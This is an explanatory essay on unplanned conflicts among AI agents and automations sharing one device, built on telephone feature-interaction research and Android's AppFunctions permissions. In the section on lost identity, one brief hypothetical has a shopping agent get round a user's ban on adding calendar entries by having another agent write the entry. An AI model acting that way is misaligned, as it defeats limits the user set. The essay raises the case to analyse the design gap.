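# Unplanned interactions among AI agents and automations that share one device

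## Features, agents and the feature interaction problem

A feature interaction is a change in how one feature of a system behaves because another feature is present. The idea comes from telephone engineers, who found that call forwarding and call screening, for example, each worked correctly alone, but one could defeat the other on the same call. The same thing can happen on a phone or laptop where AI assistants, automation rules and add-on instructions from different makers all act on one person's calendar, messages, settings and files. Most of the vocabulary for describing such conflicts, and many of the methods for handling them, also come from telephony.

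### What a feature is, and why telephones have so many

A feature is an added unit of function with its own purpose. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the telephone research, reports that developers add features to a core system one at a time, often years apart, and usually test each one alone or with one particular service. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Pamela Zave, who worked on the problem at AT&T, describes a system organized by features as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on. B is the base, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation joins them. In telephony, the base is an ordinary call between two people, and F1 might be call forwarding. The descriptions of F1 and F2 can each be complete without specifying what happens when both apply, because that depends on the operation that joins them.

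Older electromechanical exchanges could offer special services only if the telephone company installed extra equipment and rewired the office. AT&T opened its first electronic central office, the No. 1 ESS, in Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965, according to a company history by McSorley and Freeman. Its computer ran a stored program, and J. J. Yostpille explained in the Bell Laboratories Record (1965) that the company could now add a service by changing program cards. Two hundred Succasunna customers were already trying five optional services, including three-way conference calls and the transfer of incoming calls to another telephone. Yostpille expected such offices to take on features "almost without limit".

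That forecast proved accurate. By 1982 the No. 1 ESS and its successor served nearly half of all Bell System lines, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982). *1A Voice Storage System* (1982) lists call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling among the services offered. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, put the number of features in a switching system in the hundreds, and Atlee (2015), in *Feature Modularity*, put it at more than a thousand.

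Zave, in *About Feature Interaction*, dates the recognition of feature combinations as a distinct problem to the early 1980s, while Bredereke dates it to the end of that decade. Perhaps Zave is referring to when engineers met the problem in their own products, and Bredereke to when a research field grew up around it. That field has held its own workshops since 1992.

Feature interactions are difficult to manage partly because there are so many possible combinations. As Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues set out in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Eight features give 28 pairs and 247 groups, and a thousand features give 499,500 pairs. Apel and colleagues expect only a small part of these combinations to interact in practice, but the share could be high in telephony. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth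 (1996) looked up the documented interactions among eight common telephone features. Twenty of the 28 pairs had at least one interaction, and there were 37 in all. The sample probably overstates the rate for features in general, because these were popular features that all modify the same thing, a call. Griffeth was concerned about the subscriber, who has to learn both what each feature does alone and what it does in combination with the others.

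### Two telephone cases

Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting sounds a tone so that the subscriber can put the first caller on hold and answer. Call forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. Both features therefore apply to the same event. If the switch forwards the call, the subscriber can't answer it; if it sounds the tone and holds the call, the other number never rings. One feature fails to work as described, as Calder and colleagues point out, although neither contains a fault. A designer could blend the two, for instance by forwarding the call only after the subscriber has ignored the tone for some seconds. That would be a new behavior that neither description includes, and somebody would have to decide on it.

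The second case involves three people. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to the numbers on a list, and C is on A's list. B has call forwarding on busy, set to C. It goes like this:

1. A dials B. The screening feature compares B's number with the list, finds no match and lets the call proceed.
2. B's line is busy, so the forwarding feature redirects the call to C.
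3. C's telephone rings, and A can talk to a person whom A's own screening should have made unreachable.

If the network blocks the redirected call, the screening works but B's forwarding fails. Calder and colleagues consider such conflicts very hard to detect because the features belong to different subscribers and may activate at different stages of the call and in different parts of the network.

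Bredereke shows why reversing the order of screening and forwarding does not help, using a household in which one line has both features. If screening runs first, a teenager can enter a forbidden number as the forwarding target, call home and get through. Running forwarding first prevents this but also breaks a legitimate use. If a subscriber blocks outgoing long-distance calls and then forwards the line to a friend in the next town, the screening blocks every incoming call. Forwarding has changed who counts as the called party, while the screening feature still relies on the older meaning.

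### Interactions that people want

Zave defines feature interaction as any way in which one or more features modify or influence another in defining how the whole system behaves. This is broader than the two cases suggest, because it includes interactions that aren't defects. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes interactions are harmful.

Her main example concerns "busy treatments", features that handle calls to a busy line by forwarding the call, trying again later or offering voice mail. In the example, each treatment has an enabling condition and a priority, and the system carries out only the enabled treatment with the highest priority. A subscriber has two treatments, B1 and B2, and B2 has the higher priority. When both are enabled, the system skips B1's action, although B1's description alone requires it. This is by definition an interaction, but the designer intended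 it, and it allows a developer to add B2 without changing B1 to include an exception.

Other interactions do no harm. In one of Atlee's examples, call screening stops a call before caller identification can act on it, and the identification isn't needed. Sometimes the same interaction is right for one person and wrong for another. For example, Alice may forward her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk today. It should not reach Carol if she is Bob's secretary and Alice has borrowed Bob's office while he is on vacation. The settings are identical in both situations, and as Zave says, the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective.

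Some researchers use "interaction" more narrowly. Apel and colleagues agree that features often cooperate usefully, but for simplicity their formal model counts only combinations that violate a specification. The broad sense is more practical for a personal device, because people often install one program specifically to override another, and they would soon switch off a tool that flagged every such effect as an error.

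### Detection and resolution, before and during use

Detection means finding that an interaction can occur or has occurred, and resolution means deciding what the system then does. In the call-waiting case, detection is finding that two features apply to the same incoming call, and resolution is choosing between the tone and the forwarding. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, list a third approach, avoidance, which is designing the system so that unwanted interactions cannot arise. They found that all the existing methods were partial solutions. Under Zave's broad definition, somebody also has to sort the wanted interactions from the unwanted ones after detection and before resolution.

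Methods also differ in whether they apply before the features run (off-line) or while they run (on-line). An engineer working off-line might compare two specifications, find that both cover a second call on a busy line, and rewrite one of them. A network component can do similar work on-line by detecting that two features have responded to the same event and picking one. Calder and colleagues observe that on-line detection is of little use without on-line resolution, since a caller is waiting, and that on-line decisions often rest on very little information about the features. The case for on-line methods gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows, because then nobody has a full description of all the features or the right to change those that other companies supply. A phone whose owner installs programs from a dozen makers has this problem from the start.

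### What plays the part of a feature on a phone or computer

On a personal device the base is the operating system with its standard apps. Three kinds of addition play the part of features.

An *automation* is a fixed rule that runs an action when a trigger occurs and its conditions hold. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), a study of smart homes, describes the trigger as an event, such as detected motion or a scheduled time, the condition as a limit on when the rule applies, such as only in night mode, and the action as a command to a device. It also shows that two rules can conflict through a connection that appears in neither of them. In its example, one rule switches off a living-room plug at night to save energy, and another turns on a security camera when everyone is away. If the camera draws its power from that plug, the first rule disables the second.

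An *agent* is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal the user gave it. An automation's maker or owner fixes its action in advance. If a user asks an agent to "find a time for the dentist this week", the model's output during the run determines which calendar entries change.

A *skill* is a packaged set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Skill Too Many* that a skill in the coding agent Claude Code is a folder with a main instruction file. The model first receives only the names and short descriptions of the installed skills, and the full instructions load after it picks one. Skills reach a user through several routes, such as a team's shared project, the user's own folder, plugins and copied collections, so a user can end up with two skills for the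 same job without anyone having chosen to have both. Yan and colleagues compare skills to software libraries that are written in ordinary language and executed by a model. An agent can therefore appear twice in Zave's sum, as a feature of the device and as the base to which skills are added as features.

Agents and automations on a device can interact through *shared state*, the data and settings that several of them can read or change, much as telephone features interact through a call. Examples include a calendar, a folder of documents and the Do Not Disturb setting that silences a phone. A call ends after some minutes, but a program can read a calendar entry that another wrote last week, so an interaction may appear long after the first program acted.

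Parts of the shared state also depend on one another, and agents can overlook these dependencies. In one test from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks for visual call alerts during a theater rehearsal. The agents, each working alone, turn on the flashing light but leave off a second setting that makes it flash when the phone is silent, although they could have checked whether silent mode was on. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents test tasks in which several agents share one computer workspace and compete for files and permissions or pass on outdated information about the state of the system. Those agents belong to one team with assigned roles, but programs that a user has collected from unrelated makers may have no common plan.

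### A running example

A constructed example, simple enough to follow through every method, has three programs on one phone:

- A *focus automation* turns Do Not Disturb on when a calendar event begins and off when it ends.
- A *delivery assistant*, which is an agent, turns Do Not Disturb off when a courier is due, so that the courier's call will ring. It also books delivery slots in the user's free time and enters them in the calendar, marked so that the focus automation ignores them.
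- A *calendar agent* moves meetings when the people involved need another time.

The first program closely resembles a schedule Google offers in Android that turns Do Not Disturb on during calendar events. For the second, the example assumes that the delivery assistant can turn Do Not Disturb off for the whole phone. Apps built for Android 15 or later can no longer do this, according to *動作の変更点*, Google's page for developers on changes in behavior.

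**Case 1. A delivery is due during a meeting.** The user has a meeting from 14:00 to 15:00, and a courier is due at 14:20. At 14:20, the focus automation requires Do Not Disturb to be on, and the delivery assistant requires it to be off. If the automation acts last, the courier's call makes no sound. If the assistant acts last, the phone can ring in the meeting. This is a *goal conflict*, in which two programs require incompatible states, so no order of execution satisfies both. Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* cites the same kind of conflict in telephony, between a feature that shows the caller's number to the person called and an unlisted number whose owner pays to keep it hidden.

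**Case 2: a delivery and a meeting both at 14:30.** On another day, the user is free from 14:30 onward. The delivery assistant is looking for a slot at the same moment that the calendar agent is looking for a new meeting time.

| Step | Delivery assistant | Calendar agent | Calendar at 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the calendar | | free |
| 2 | | reads the calendar | free |
| 3 | writes a delivery at 14:30 | | delivery |
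| 4 | | moves the meeting to 14:30 | delivery and meeting |

Each program checked before it wrote, and each check was correct at the time. But by step 4, the calendar agent was acting on a reading that step 3 had made out of date. This is a *race*, a wrong result that occurs only because two programs' reads and writes overlap in time. The goals are compatible, since the afternoon has room for both entries. If either program had finished before the other began, the second would have seen the new entry and picked another time.

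Zave describes a telephone race that could go on indefinitely. A feature called Call ASAP waits until two phones are idle, rings its own subscriber and then rings the other person. Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other. When both phones become idle, both copies of the feature start dialing at about the same time. Neither can reach both people, so both give up, wait equally long and collide again.

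One way to tell the two kinds of conflict apart is to imagine the programs running one after the other, in each possible order. Case 1 fails in both orders, and will fail every time a courier comes during a meeting. Case 2 works in both, and its failure may not recur if the programs run again a few seconds apart, which makes it easy to miss in testing. A race can also lead to a goal conflict. At 14:30 on the double-booked day, the focus automation turns Do Not Disturb on for the meeting while the delivery assistant turns it off for the courier.

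## How separately correct programs come to conflict

"Goal conflict" and "race" describe how two programs fail together, but not why programs that each work alone come to do so. Telephone engineers began sorting the causes in the early 1990s. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) grouped typical interactions by cause, since problems with the same cause may have the same solution. The paper came from Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone companies. "IN" stands for intelligent network, an extension of the telephone system meant to let competing suppliers add services quickly. Much like that network, a phone can run programs from many makers.

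Bredereke gives their list of causes in full:

| Group | Causes |
|---|---|
| Violated assumptions | naming, availability of data, administrative domain, control of the call, signaling protocol |
| Limits of the network | few signals available to the customer's equipment, few ways for network components to communicate |
| Problems of distributed systems in general | contention for resources, personalized copies of a feature, timing and races, support spread over several components, operations that another program can interrupt halfway |

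*Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999) describes this as probably the most accepted way of classifying interactions. Some of the headings concern telephone hardware, but the mechanisms behind them also occur on phones and laptops.

### Several responses to one event

The same event can trigger two features that each contain a complete response to it. The benchmark's opening example pairs call waiting with Answer Call, which connects callers to an answering service when the line is busy. This resembles the earlier case of call waiting and forwarding on busy.

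Sometimes the outcome depends on which program responds first. *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, by Lennox and Schulzrinne, describes a server that looks for a person by calling several destinations at once and connects the first to answer. If one destination forwards its calls to voice mail, the voice mail picks up before any person can, and the server cancels the other calls. The caller can't reach the person, who may be sitting next to a ringing phone. Simultaneous calling and call forwarding are both meant to deliver the call, and nobody chose to give voice mail priority over the person.

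A meeting invitation could cause the same trouble on a laptop. If a calendar agent proposes another time while a mail assistant declines the invitation, the organizer receives two conflicting replies.

### Contention for one resource

Features with compatible purposes may still need the same limited resource at the same time. Three-way calling and call waiting both use a bridge, the equipment that lets a line take part in a second call. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) describes switches in which each line has only one bridge. If a subscriber talking to B uses call waiting to accept a call from C, the bridge is in use, and an attempt to start a three-way call fails. *Wholesale*, a product guide from the telephone company CenturyLink, lists the two features as compatible on one line but states that call waiting does not work during a three-way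 call.

Programs can also compete for a limited allowance. In one of Bredereke's cases, two telephone features each need a database lookup. Originating call screening looks up a list of forbidden numbers, and area number calling, which lets a company such as Domino's Pizza advertise one number for all its branches, looks up the branch for the caller's area. But a switch may permit only one lookup per call, to prevent infinite loops, which are another kind of interaction. Screening uses that lookup, so a household that subscribes to screening can't reach the pizza company through its advertised number.

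Suppose a mail provider limits how many requests a user's programs can make per hour. An assistant that indexes old mail uses the whole allowance, so the delivery assistant misses the courier's notice. A larger allowance would end this conflict, but not the one over Do Not Disturb at 14:20, where the two programs require opposite values of the same setting.

### One program's action triggers another

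One feature's output may trigger another feature. Call Blocking, as Zave describes it, plays a ringing sound to an unwelcome caller without ringing any phone. The call goes unanswered, which triggers voice mail, so the caller can still leave a message.

A feature can also remove an event that another needs. Automatic callback lets a caller who hears a busy signal ask the network to set up the call once the line is free. If the other person has call waiting, the switch never sends the busy signal, so the caller can't activate callback. Lennox and Schulzrinne describe a similar case in Internet telephony, where call forwarding on busy keeps the busy signal from reaching a feature that retries busy lines. They consider the problem more serious there than in the telephone network, because a telephone switch would generally run both features and could resolve the conflict locally, while on the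 Internet the forwarding may run in the other person's own equipment.

The running example avoids this kind of problem only because the delivery assistant marks its calendar entries so that the focus automation ignores them. Without the mark, the focus automation would turn on Do Not Disturb at the start of every booked delivery slot, and the phone wouldn't ring when the courier called. In a home, one rule can also trigger another through a physical change, such as when a heater warms a room and a second rule responds to the temperature.

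### Loops and repeated retries

If the chain of triggers leads back to its start, it can run indefinitely. In the simplest telephone case, A forwards all calls to B, and B forwards all calls to A.

Zave describes a loop that is harder to spot. An employer introduces a Mobility service, and Alice signs up. Her office number now forwards calls to the service, which forwards them to the location listed in her personal data. When that location is her office, the service sends the call to her office number, which sends it back to the service. A test on a day when Alice is traveling would not reveal the loop, because her data would list a different location.

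Two programs can also keep obstructing each other without passing anything between them. The two copies of Call ASAP from the earlier example do this. Each copy checks that both phones are idle before it dials, and if any action fails, it sets a timer and starts again. Step by step, Zave's case runs as follows:

1. Alice is on the phone. She and Bob are working on an urgent project, and at around the same time each activates Call ASAP to reach the other.
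2. Alice's call ends. Both copies of the feature find both phones idle.
3. Alice's copy calls Alice, and Bob's copy calls Bob.
4. Each copy then tries the other person, whose phone is now in use. Both attempts fail.
5. Both timers run for about the same time, during which both phones are idle. The copies then return to step 2.

Timers of different lengths would probably let one copy finish. In a case similar to the benchmark, automatic callback competes with automatic recall, a feature that dials one's last caller. The attempts collide in the same way, but Au and Atlee mention that the two users can choose after each failure whether to activate the features again, so one of them will eventually give up or wait a little longer. Call ASAP retries automatically, without giving a user the chance to break the pattern.

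In a hypothetical case, two file assistants on one device might get into a loop because one sorts documents into folders by project and the other sorts them by date. Each would keep moving the files the other had just sorted until the user noticed.

### One signal with two meanings

A telephone keypad has twelve buttons, and features from different makers have to share them. On Bell's calling card service, pressing # starts a new call without entering the card details again. In the Meridian voice-mail system, # marks the end of a mailbox number or a password. A traveler who uses the card to call the mailbox and presses # loses the connection. According to Bredereke, Bell solved this by adding another signal, a # held down for at least two seconds.

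Events can be ambiguous in the same way. In another of Zave's cases, Alice asks a conference server to call her at 2 p.m. at an address that has a Find Me feature, which tries to locate her. This takes a while, so Find Me plays an announcement asking the caller to wait. The server treats the voice as a sign that somebody has answered and prompts for a PIN. When no PIN arrives, the server hangs up before Alice can get to a phone.

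Do Not Disturb is either on or off, but each state can have several meanings. Suppose a messaging assistant sends "I'm in a meeting" whenever the setting is on. The reply is accurate when the focus automation turned the setting on, but false if the user turned it on to take a nap.

### An assumption that a later program breaks

Designers leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention, and a later feature can make one of them untrue. Zave describes a call-waiting feature that interrupts every media channel of the person on hold. This is sensible when calls carry only voice. Once somebody adds a videophone feature, taking a second voice call also cuts off the video, which could have continued.

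In the best-known e-mail case, a message arrives encrypted, the recipient's software decrypts it, and the forwarding feature sends the readable text to a third person. Decryption and forwarding both work correctly, but the sender was relying on the message staying encrypted. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) uses this case as a motivating example, taking it from a standard test system with seven optional features and ten known unwanted interactions. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) counts 27 interactions among ten features in an e-mail system by Hall that draws on AT&T's experience. The counts cover different sets of features, and the smaller one includes only unwanted interactions, but both suggest that the problem extends beyond telephone calls.

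An assumption about who uses a folder could fail in the same way on a laptop. For example, an automation might copy everything in a "Scans" folder to a drive the whole family shares, because the folder has only ever held recipes. If the user later installs an agent that files scanned documents, it might put a medical letter in that folder, and the automation would copy the letter to the family drive. Whoever wrote the copying rule made no mistake at the time, and the agent chose a reasonable folder.

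### Lost identity and lost intent

When one program acts through another, the second may receive the request without knowing who made it or why. Two cases from Zave show how this defeats features meant to protect people. One concerns e-mail:

1. Bob wants to stay anonymous in his correspondence with Alice. She knows only an alias at a remailer, a service that passes her messages on to his real address.
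2. Alice writes to the alias. The remailer replaces the alias with Bob's real address and sends the message on, still with Alice as the sender.
3. Bob is on vacation and has an automatic reply switched on. His mail software receives an ordinary message from Alice to his real address and answers it at once.
4. The answer goes directly to Alice with Bob's real address as the sender, and she learns who he is.

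Only the alias showed that Bob wanted to be anonymous, and the remailer had to remove it to deliver the message. The message then reached the autoresponder with nothing to distinguish it from any other.

In the telephone case, the change of address happens at the other end:

1. Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Bob forwards all his calls to Carol.
2. Alice calls Bob. The forwarding feature redirects the call and changes its source address from Alice's to Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for this part of the call.
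3. Carol's blocking feature compares Bob's address with its list and finds no match.
4. Carol's phone rings, and the caller is Alice.

If Carol misses the call and later uses a feature that returns it, the feature calls Bob's address, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

Banning address changes would prevent this, but people want some of those changes. Zave mentions a physician who calls patients from home under a professional address, which keeps the home number private and lets patients recognize the caller. Bredereke's approach is to have each feature specify whether it concerns a telephone, a person or a role that someone fills, so a screening list would specify which of these it blocks.

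Programs can also conflict when a request's purpose is lost as one program passes it to another. For example, Alice calls a sales group to reach any salesperson, and the group's forwarding feature sends her call to Bob, a representative on duty. His cell phone is off, so his personal voice mail offers to take a message. The group's feature could have found another salesperson, but the voice mail handled the call as if Alice had wanted Bob in particular.

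Both kinds of loss could plausibly occur between agents. Suppose a user forbids a shopping agent from adding calendar entries. The shopping agent passes its request to the calendar agent, which writes the entry under its own name. A rule that checks only the writer's name allows it. Or suppose the delivery assistant books a delivery for Wednesday because the user will be at home. The entry records the time but not the reason, and the calendar agent later moves it to a free hour on Thursday, when nobody is home.

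### Which benchmark classes fit a device with one user

Besides sorting interactions by cause, the fuller version of the benchmark, *A feature interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, uses a second, independent classification. It depends on how many users and network components take part. Au and Atlee list the 22 numbered examples in these classes:

| Class | Examples | One of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
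| One user, one component | 5 | call waiting and Answer Call |
| One user, several components | 3 | calling card and voice mail |
| Several users, one component | 2 | call screening and call forwarding |
| Several users, several components | 8 | automatic callback and automatic recall |
| Customer against system | 4 | long-distance calling and charging by message |

Lennox and Schulzrinne's analysis suggests that a phone with one user fits the class with one user and several components better than the top row, even though it is one physical machine, because its programs come from different makers. They expect existing methods for single-component interactions to carry over to the Internet when the features run in one device, or in several devices under one organization. The difficulty begins when the suppliers do not cooperate, because nobody can then describe all the features together and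 settle their interactions at design time.

Only three of the benchmark's 22 numbered examples belong to that class, although it is the one that matters most on a personal device. But these may be among the easier conflicts. Lennox and Schulzrinne roughly equate the class with "cooperative" interactions, in which everyone involved would prefer to avoid the conflict. In "adversarial" interactions, somebody is trying to get around another person's feature and may lie to do it. Interactions between programs that serve the same user should mostly be cooperative, unless the programs' makers have commercial reasons to compete for the user's attention.

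The classes of conflict that involve several users also apply once a program contacts anyone else. The courier and the people invited to a meeting may have their own agents, and two calendar agents that keep proposing new times to each other would resemble the interaction between callback and recall. Conflicts between customer and system have a counterpart too, because the maker of the operating system can restrict what an installed program does. Google, for example, limits apps that turn off Do Not Disturb.

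### Whether new technology removes the causes

Zave's answer to the suggestion that Internet telephony would make feature interactions go away was "Not a chance." She lists eight common causes:

- Some features create particular exceptions to more general ones.
- People who communicate have conflicting goals and pursue them with their features.
- There are many possible treatments for the same condition.
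- One feature fills a role that another refers to.
- Several parties use a protocol designed for two.
- Features depend on assumptions about technology, and technology changes.
- Features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user.
- One signal has more than one meaning.

She argues that Internet technology relieves only the last of these, and that having more independent suppliers creates new occasions for the rest.

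Lennox and Schulzrinne's comparison mostly supports her. Internet telephones exchange detailed messages instead of tones, and addresses are so plentiful that a person can have one for each role and device. But plentiful addresses also let an unwelcome caller get around a block by switching to a new one. The comparison also shows that individual conflicts can disappear even where their cause remains. For instance, Internet calls can join several people without a conference bridge, which removes the shortage behind the three-way calling example, but features can still compete for a listener's attention.

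TINA, a proposed telephone architecture designed almost from scratch, provides more evidence. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against it and found that several interactions were still possible, including the forwarding loop, the conflict between callback and recall, and the conflict between showing and hiding a caller's number. Bredereke attributes the remaining interactions to violated assumptions or conflicting goals, neither of which depends on the equipment.

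None of this work deals with agents that choose their actions at run time, so applying the argument to them takes some extrapolation. Such agents clearly still face conflicting goals and scarce resources. Unlike a fixed rule, though, an agent may find an action that avoids the conflict. At 14:20 the delivery assistant could ask the courier to send a text message, and Do Not Disturb could stay on. But the agent has to notice the conflict first, and the *Implicit Intelligence* test gives some reason to doubt that it would. Agents in that test turned on a flashing light without checking whether it would work in silent mode.

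Agents probably make two of the causes worse. An automation treats a given condition the same way every time, so an engineer can list its possible clashes. An agent might answer an invitation on Monday but move a meeting to make room for a similar one on Tuesday, so two agents that worked well together for a month could collide even if the user installed nothing new. Assumptions about an agent's behavior are also less reliable, because a new version of its model can change that behavior. Lennox and Schulzrinne were already worried about amateur feature designers because Internet telephony lets users write scripts to handle their own calls. With an agent, a user can create a feature in one sentence, and there may be no script to inspect.

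Internet telephony engineers reduced ambiguity by giving each meaning its own signal, but ambiguity could return with agents because they often exchange requests in ordinary language. "Clear my afternoon" could mean declining the meetings, moving them or deleting the entries. Fixed signals, however, work only if the receiving system recognizes them. Lennox and Schulzrinne propose that callers attach explicit wishes to a call, such as "do-not-forward", but note that a wish to reach only the family goldfish is useless if the receiving system has no such category. A language model could probably interpret that wish, though it might misinterpret a more ordinary one.

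## What operating systems control when several agents act

Agents reach the calendar, the settings and other apps through the operating system, so the system could prevent some of their conflicts in two ways. *Access control* determines which programs may use which apps and data. *Conflict management* determines what happens when two programs that both have permission make conflicting requests. Access control could keep the delivery assistant in the running example out of the calendar. But once the user has let both the assistant and the calendar agent write there, a permission check can't determine whether a delivery or a meeting gets the 14:30 slot. Android's controls for agents are mostly access control, and the few that settle conflicts apply in narrow circumstances.

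### A phone with three agents

Samsung's Galaxy S26, introduced in February 2026, has three agents: Samsung's Bixby, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. Owners pick a preferred assistant in the settings and can choose which one opens when they hold down the side button (Android Authority, *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has*, 2026). Perplexity works in five Samsung apps (Samsung, *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility*, 2026). *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), a post for Android developers, gives the example of a user who asks Gemini for cat pictures from Samsung Gallery and sees them without leaving the Gemini app.

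| Agent | How the user starts it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bixby | side button, if the user assigns it | device settings, such as how long the screen stays on |
| Gemini | long press of the side button | Samsung Gallery; calendar, notes and task apps; selected food, grocery and ride apps |
| Perplexity | "Hey Plex" or a long press of the side button | Samsung Notes, Clock, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar; some apps from other makers |

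Gemini and Perplexity can therefore both reach a user's photos, notes and calendar. Agents may come to share control of settings too. *PSA* (Kerns, 2026) reports that a Gemini feature called Device Help can change several settings in one tap on any Pixel phone with Android 17, and that Google plans to bring it to more devices. If it reaches Galaxy phones, Bixby might keep the screen on for someone reading a recipe while Gemini shortens the screen timeout to save power.

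Won-Joon Choi, a Samsung president, calls Galaxy AI "an orchestrator" of different forms of AI. Samsung's announcement explains how users choose among the agents, but includes no rule for agents whose tasks conflict. Choosing an agent only determines which one receives a request, so a task the user gave Perplexity in the morning can still conflict with one Gemini receives in the afternoon.

### An AppFunctions call, step by step

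AppFunctions is an Android framework, available from Android 16, through which an app offers specific actions to agents. Google compares it to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools on servers, except that AppFunctions runs on the phone. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, part of Google's documentation, uses a calendar entry as one of its examples. Together with *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to Android's source code, it allows a fairly complete reconstruction of a call:

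1. The developer of a calendar app declares a "create event" function in a file that comes with the app. The file lists the function's parameters, such as a title and a start time.
2. When the user installs or updates the app, Android adds this description to a searchable index.
3. An agent searches the index, finds the function and checks whether the app currently has it switched on.
4. The user asks for a birthday party next Monday at 6 p.m. The agent's model selects the function and fills in the title and time.
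5. Android checks the request. It confirms the agent's identity, any company policy on the phone, the agent's permission to use this app, and whether the function is still switched on.
6. Android starts the relevant part of the calendar app and passes it the request. The app does the work and returns a result or an error.
7. Android records the call in an access history.

In step 5, Android checks whether the function is still on, because the agent's information from step 3 may be out of date. This is a sensible guard against the kind of error that caused the double booking, but Android confirms only that "create event" is still available and doesn't check whether 14:30 is still free.

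Google still describes AppFunctions as experimental and lets only a limited number of apps and agents use the whole process. As of May 2026, app developers could connect to Gemini only through a private preview, although Gemini could already use AppFunctions with some calendar, notes and task apps.

### Permissions for each agent and app

The permission check in step 5 has several layers. According to the source-code guide, the agent needs a general permission to execute app functions and a place on a list of approved agents, which Google can update remotely. Android then looks up *access flags* for that particular agent and that particular app:

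| Flag | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-granted | 1 | the system allowed access in advance |
| Other granted | 2 | someone allowed access by another route, such as a developer's tool |
| Other denied | 4 | someone refused access by such a route, or the agent gave it up |
| User granted | 8 | the user allowed access |
| User denied | 16 | the user refused access |

Each value is a separate binary digit, so one number can hold several flags. The number 17, for example, is 16 + 1 and means that the system allowed access in advance but the user refused it. Android can record this conflict between the system's setting and the user's choice for one agent, but it has no flag for a conflict between agents. Three agents and five apps make 15 agent-app pairs, each with its own flags, and none of these flags relates one agent to another. If the user has allowed both Gemini and Perplexity to use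 the calendar, their flags are the same and provide no basis for giving either agent priority.

In August 2026, version 37.2 of Android's programming interface added settings screens where users can review these pairs. Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager* describes screens that show the apps a given agent can use, the agents that can use a given app, and the permission for a single pair. An agent can also open a session that remembers the user's consent for one conversation, so it doesn't have to ask twice about the same app. The session closes automatically after a time limit, according to Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession*.

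If an app hasn't adopted the new controls, Android gives agents "always allow" access to it by default, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, and the user has to find the setting to restrict them. Several agents could therefore have access to the same app without the user having considered the combination.

### What the access history records

For each call, the history stores the agent, the app, the time, how long the call took, an identifier that groups related calls, and a reason. According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution*, an agent can attribute an action to a user's request, a task the user scheduled or something else, and can link to the original interaction. This partly addresses the loss of intent that Zave described in telephone calls. Someone who finds an unexpected delivery in the calendar could learn that it came from a scheduled task and not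 from a recent request.

The columns listed in the source-code guide do not include the function's name, the values the agent supplied or the calendar's earlier contents. After the double booking, the history would show that two agents used the calendar within a few seconds of each other, but not that both wrote to 14:30, or even that both wrote anything. A tool could use the history to identify the agents that might be responsible, but it would also need the calendar's own data to detect the conflict.

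In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises users a simpler display, a page showing which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. In August 2026, Android Authority found a new settings page in a test version of Android. The page is for agents that can read information or take actions in apps, apparently including agents other than Gemini.

### Two permitted agents in one calendar

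Suppose the delivery assistant and the calendar agent both have permission to use AppFunctions, and the calendar app offers functions for listing, creating and moving events. The double booking then takes two calls from each agent, one to list events and one to change them, and all four calls pass every check.

Android hands incoming calls to a pool of threads, so it can process calls from different agents at the same time. This failure could still happen if Android processed calls one by one, because each agent reads the calendar in one call and writes to it in another, and the other agent can write in between. To prevent this, Android would have to treat an agent's read and write as a unit, as the methods for concurrent work in a later section do.

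Android's documented interface for app functions has no method for reserving an app for one agent, queuing a call or assigning a priority. Its methods let programs find functions, run them, check whether they are on, watch for changes to them, and register or switch off functions of their own. Android can notify an agent when a calendar function becomes unavailable, but not when another agent changes the calendar. A calendar app could switch off "create event" to protect one agent's work in progress, but that would block every agent, including that one.

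The app itself could also check whether the time is still free before creating an entry, and return an error if it isn't. AppFunctions lets developers explain an error to the agent, which could then choose another time. But people sometimes double-book on purpose, for instance to keep two options open until one is confirmed, and a calendar that refused every overlap would prevent this.

A more selective app might let the calendar agent override the delivery assistant, or allow only the agent that created an entry to move it. Either rule requires the app to identify the calling agent. Android 16 gave the app the caller's name, but from Android 17 the app receives an empty string instead, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike so that users would get predictable results. The change probably also makes it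 harder for an app's maker to favor its own agent. But, as with the forwarded call that got past Carol's block, the program that receives the request can no longer identify who made it. Android still records the agent's name in the access history, so any ranking of agents would have to come from Android or from the agents themselves.

Android does have a way to settle conflicts over Do Not Disturb. Under Android 15's limits on apps, each app contributes its own rule, and the most restrictive active rule applies. At 14:20, the phone would stay silent for the meeting whichever program acted last. This outcome is predictable, but it is wrong for a user waiting for a courier with medicine.

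### Agents that operate apps on a virtual display

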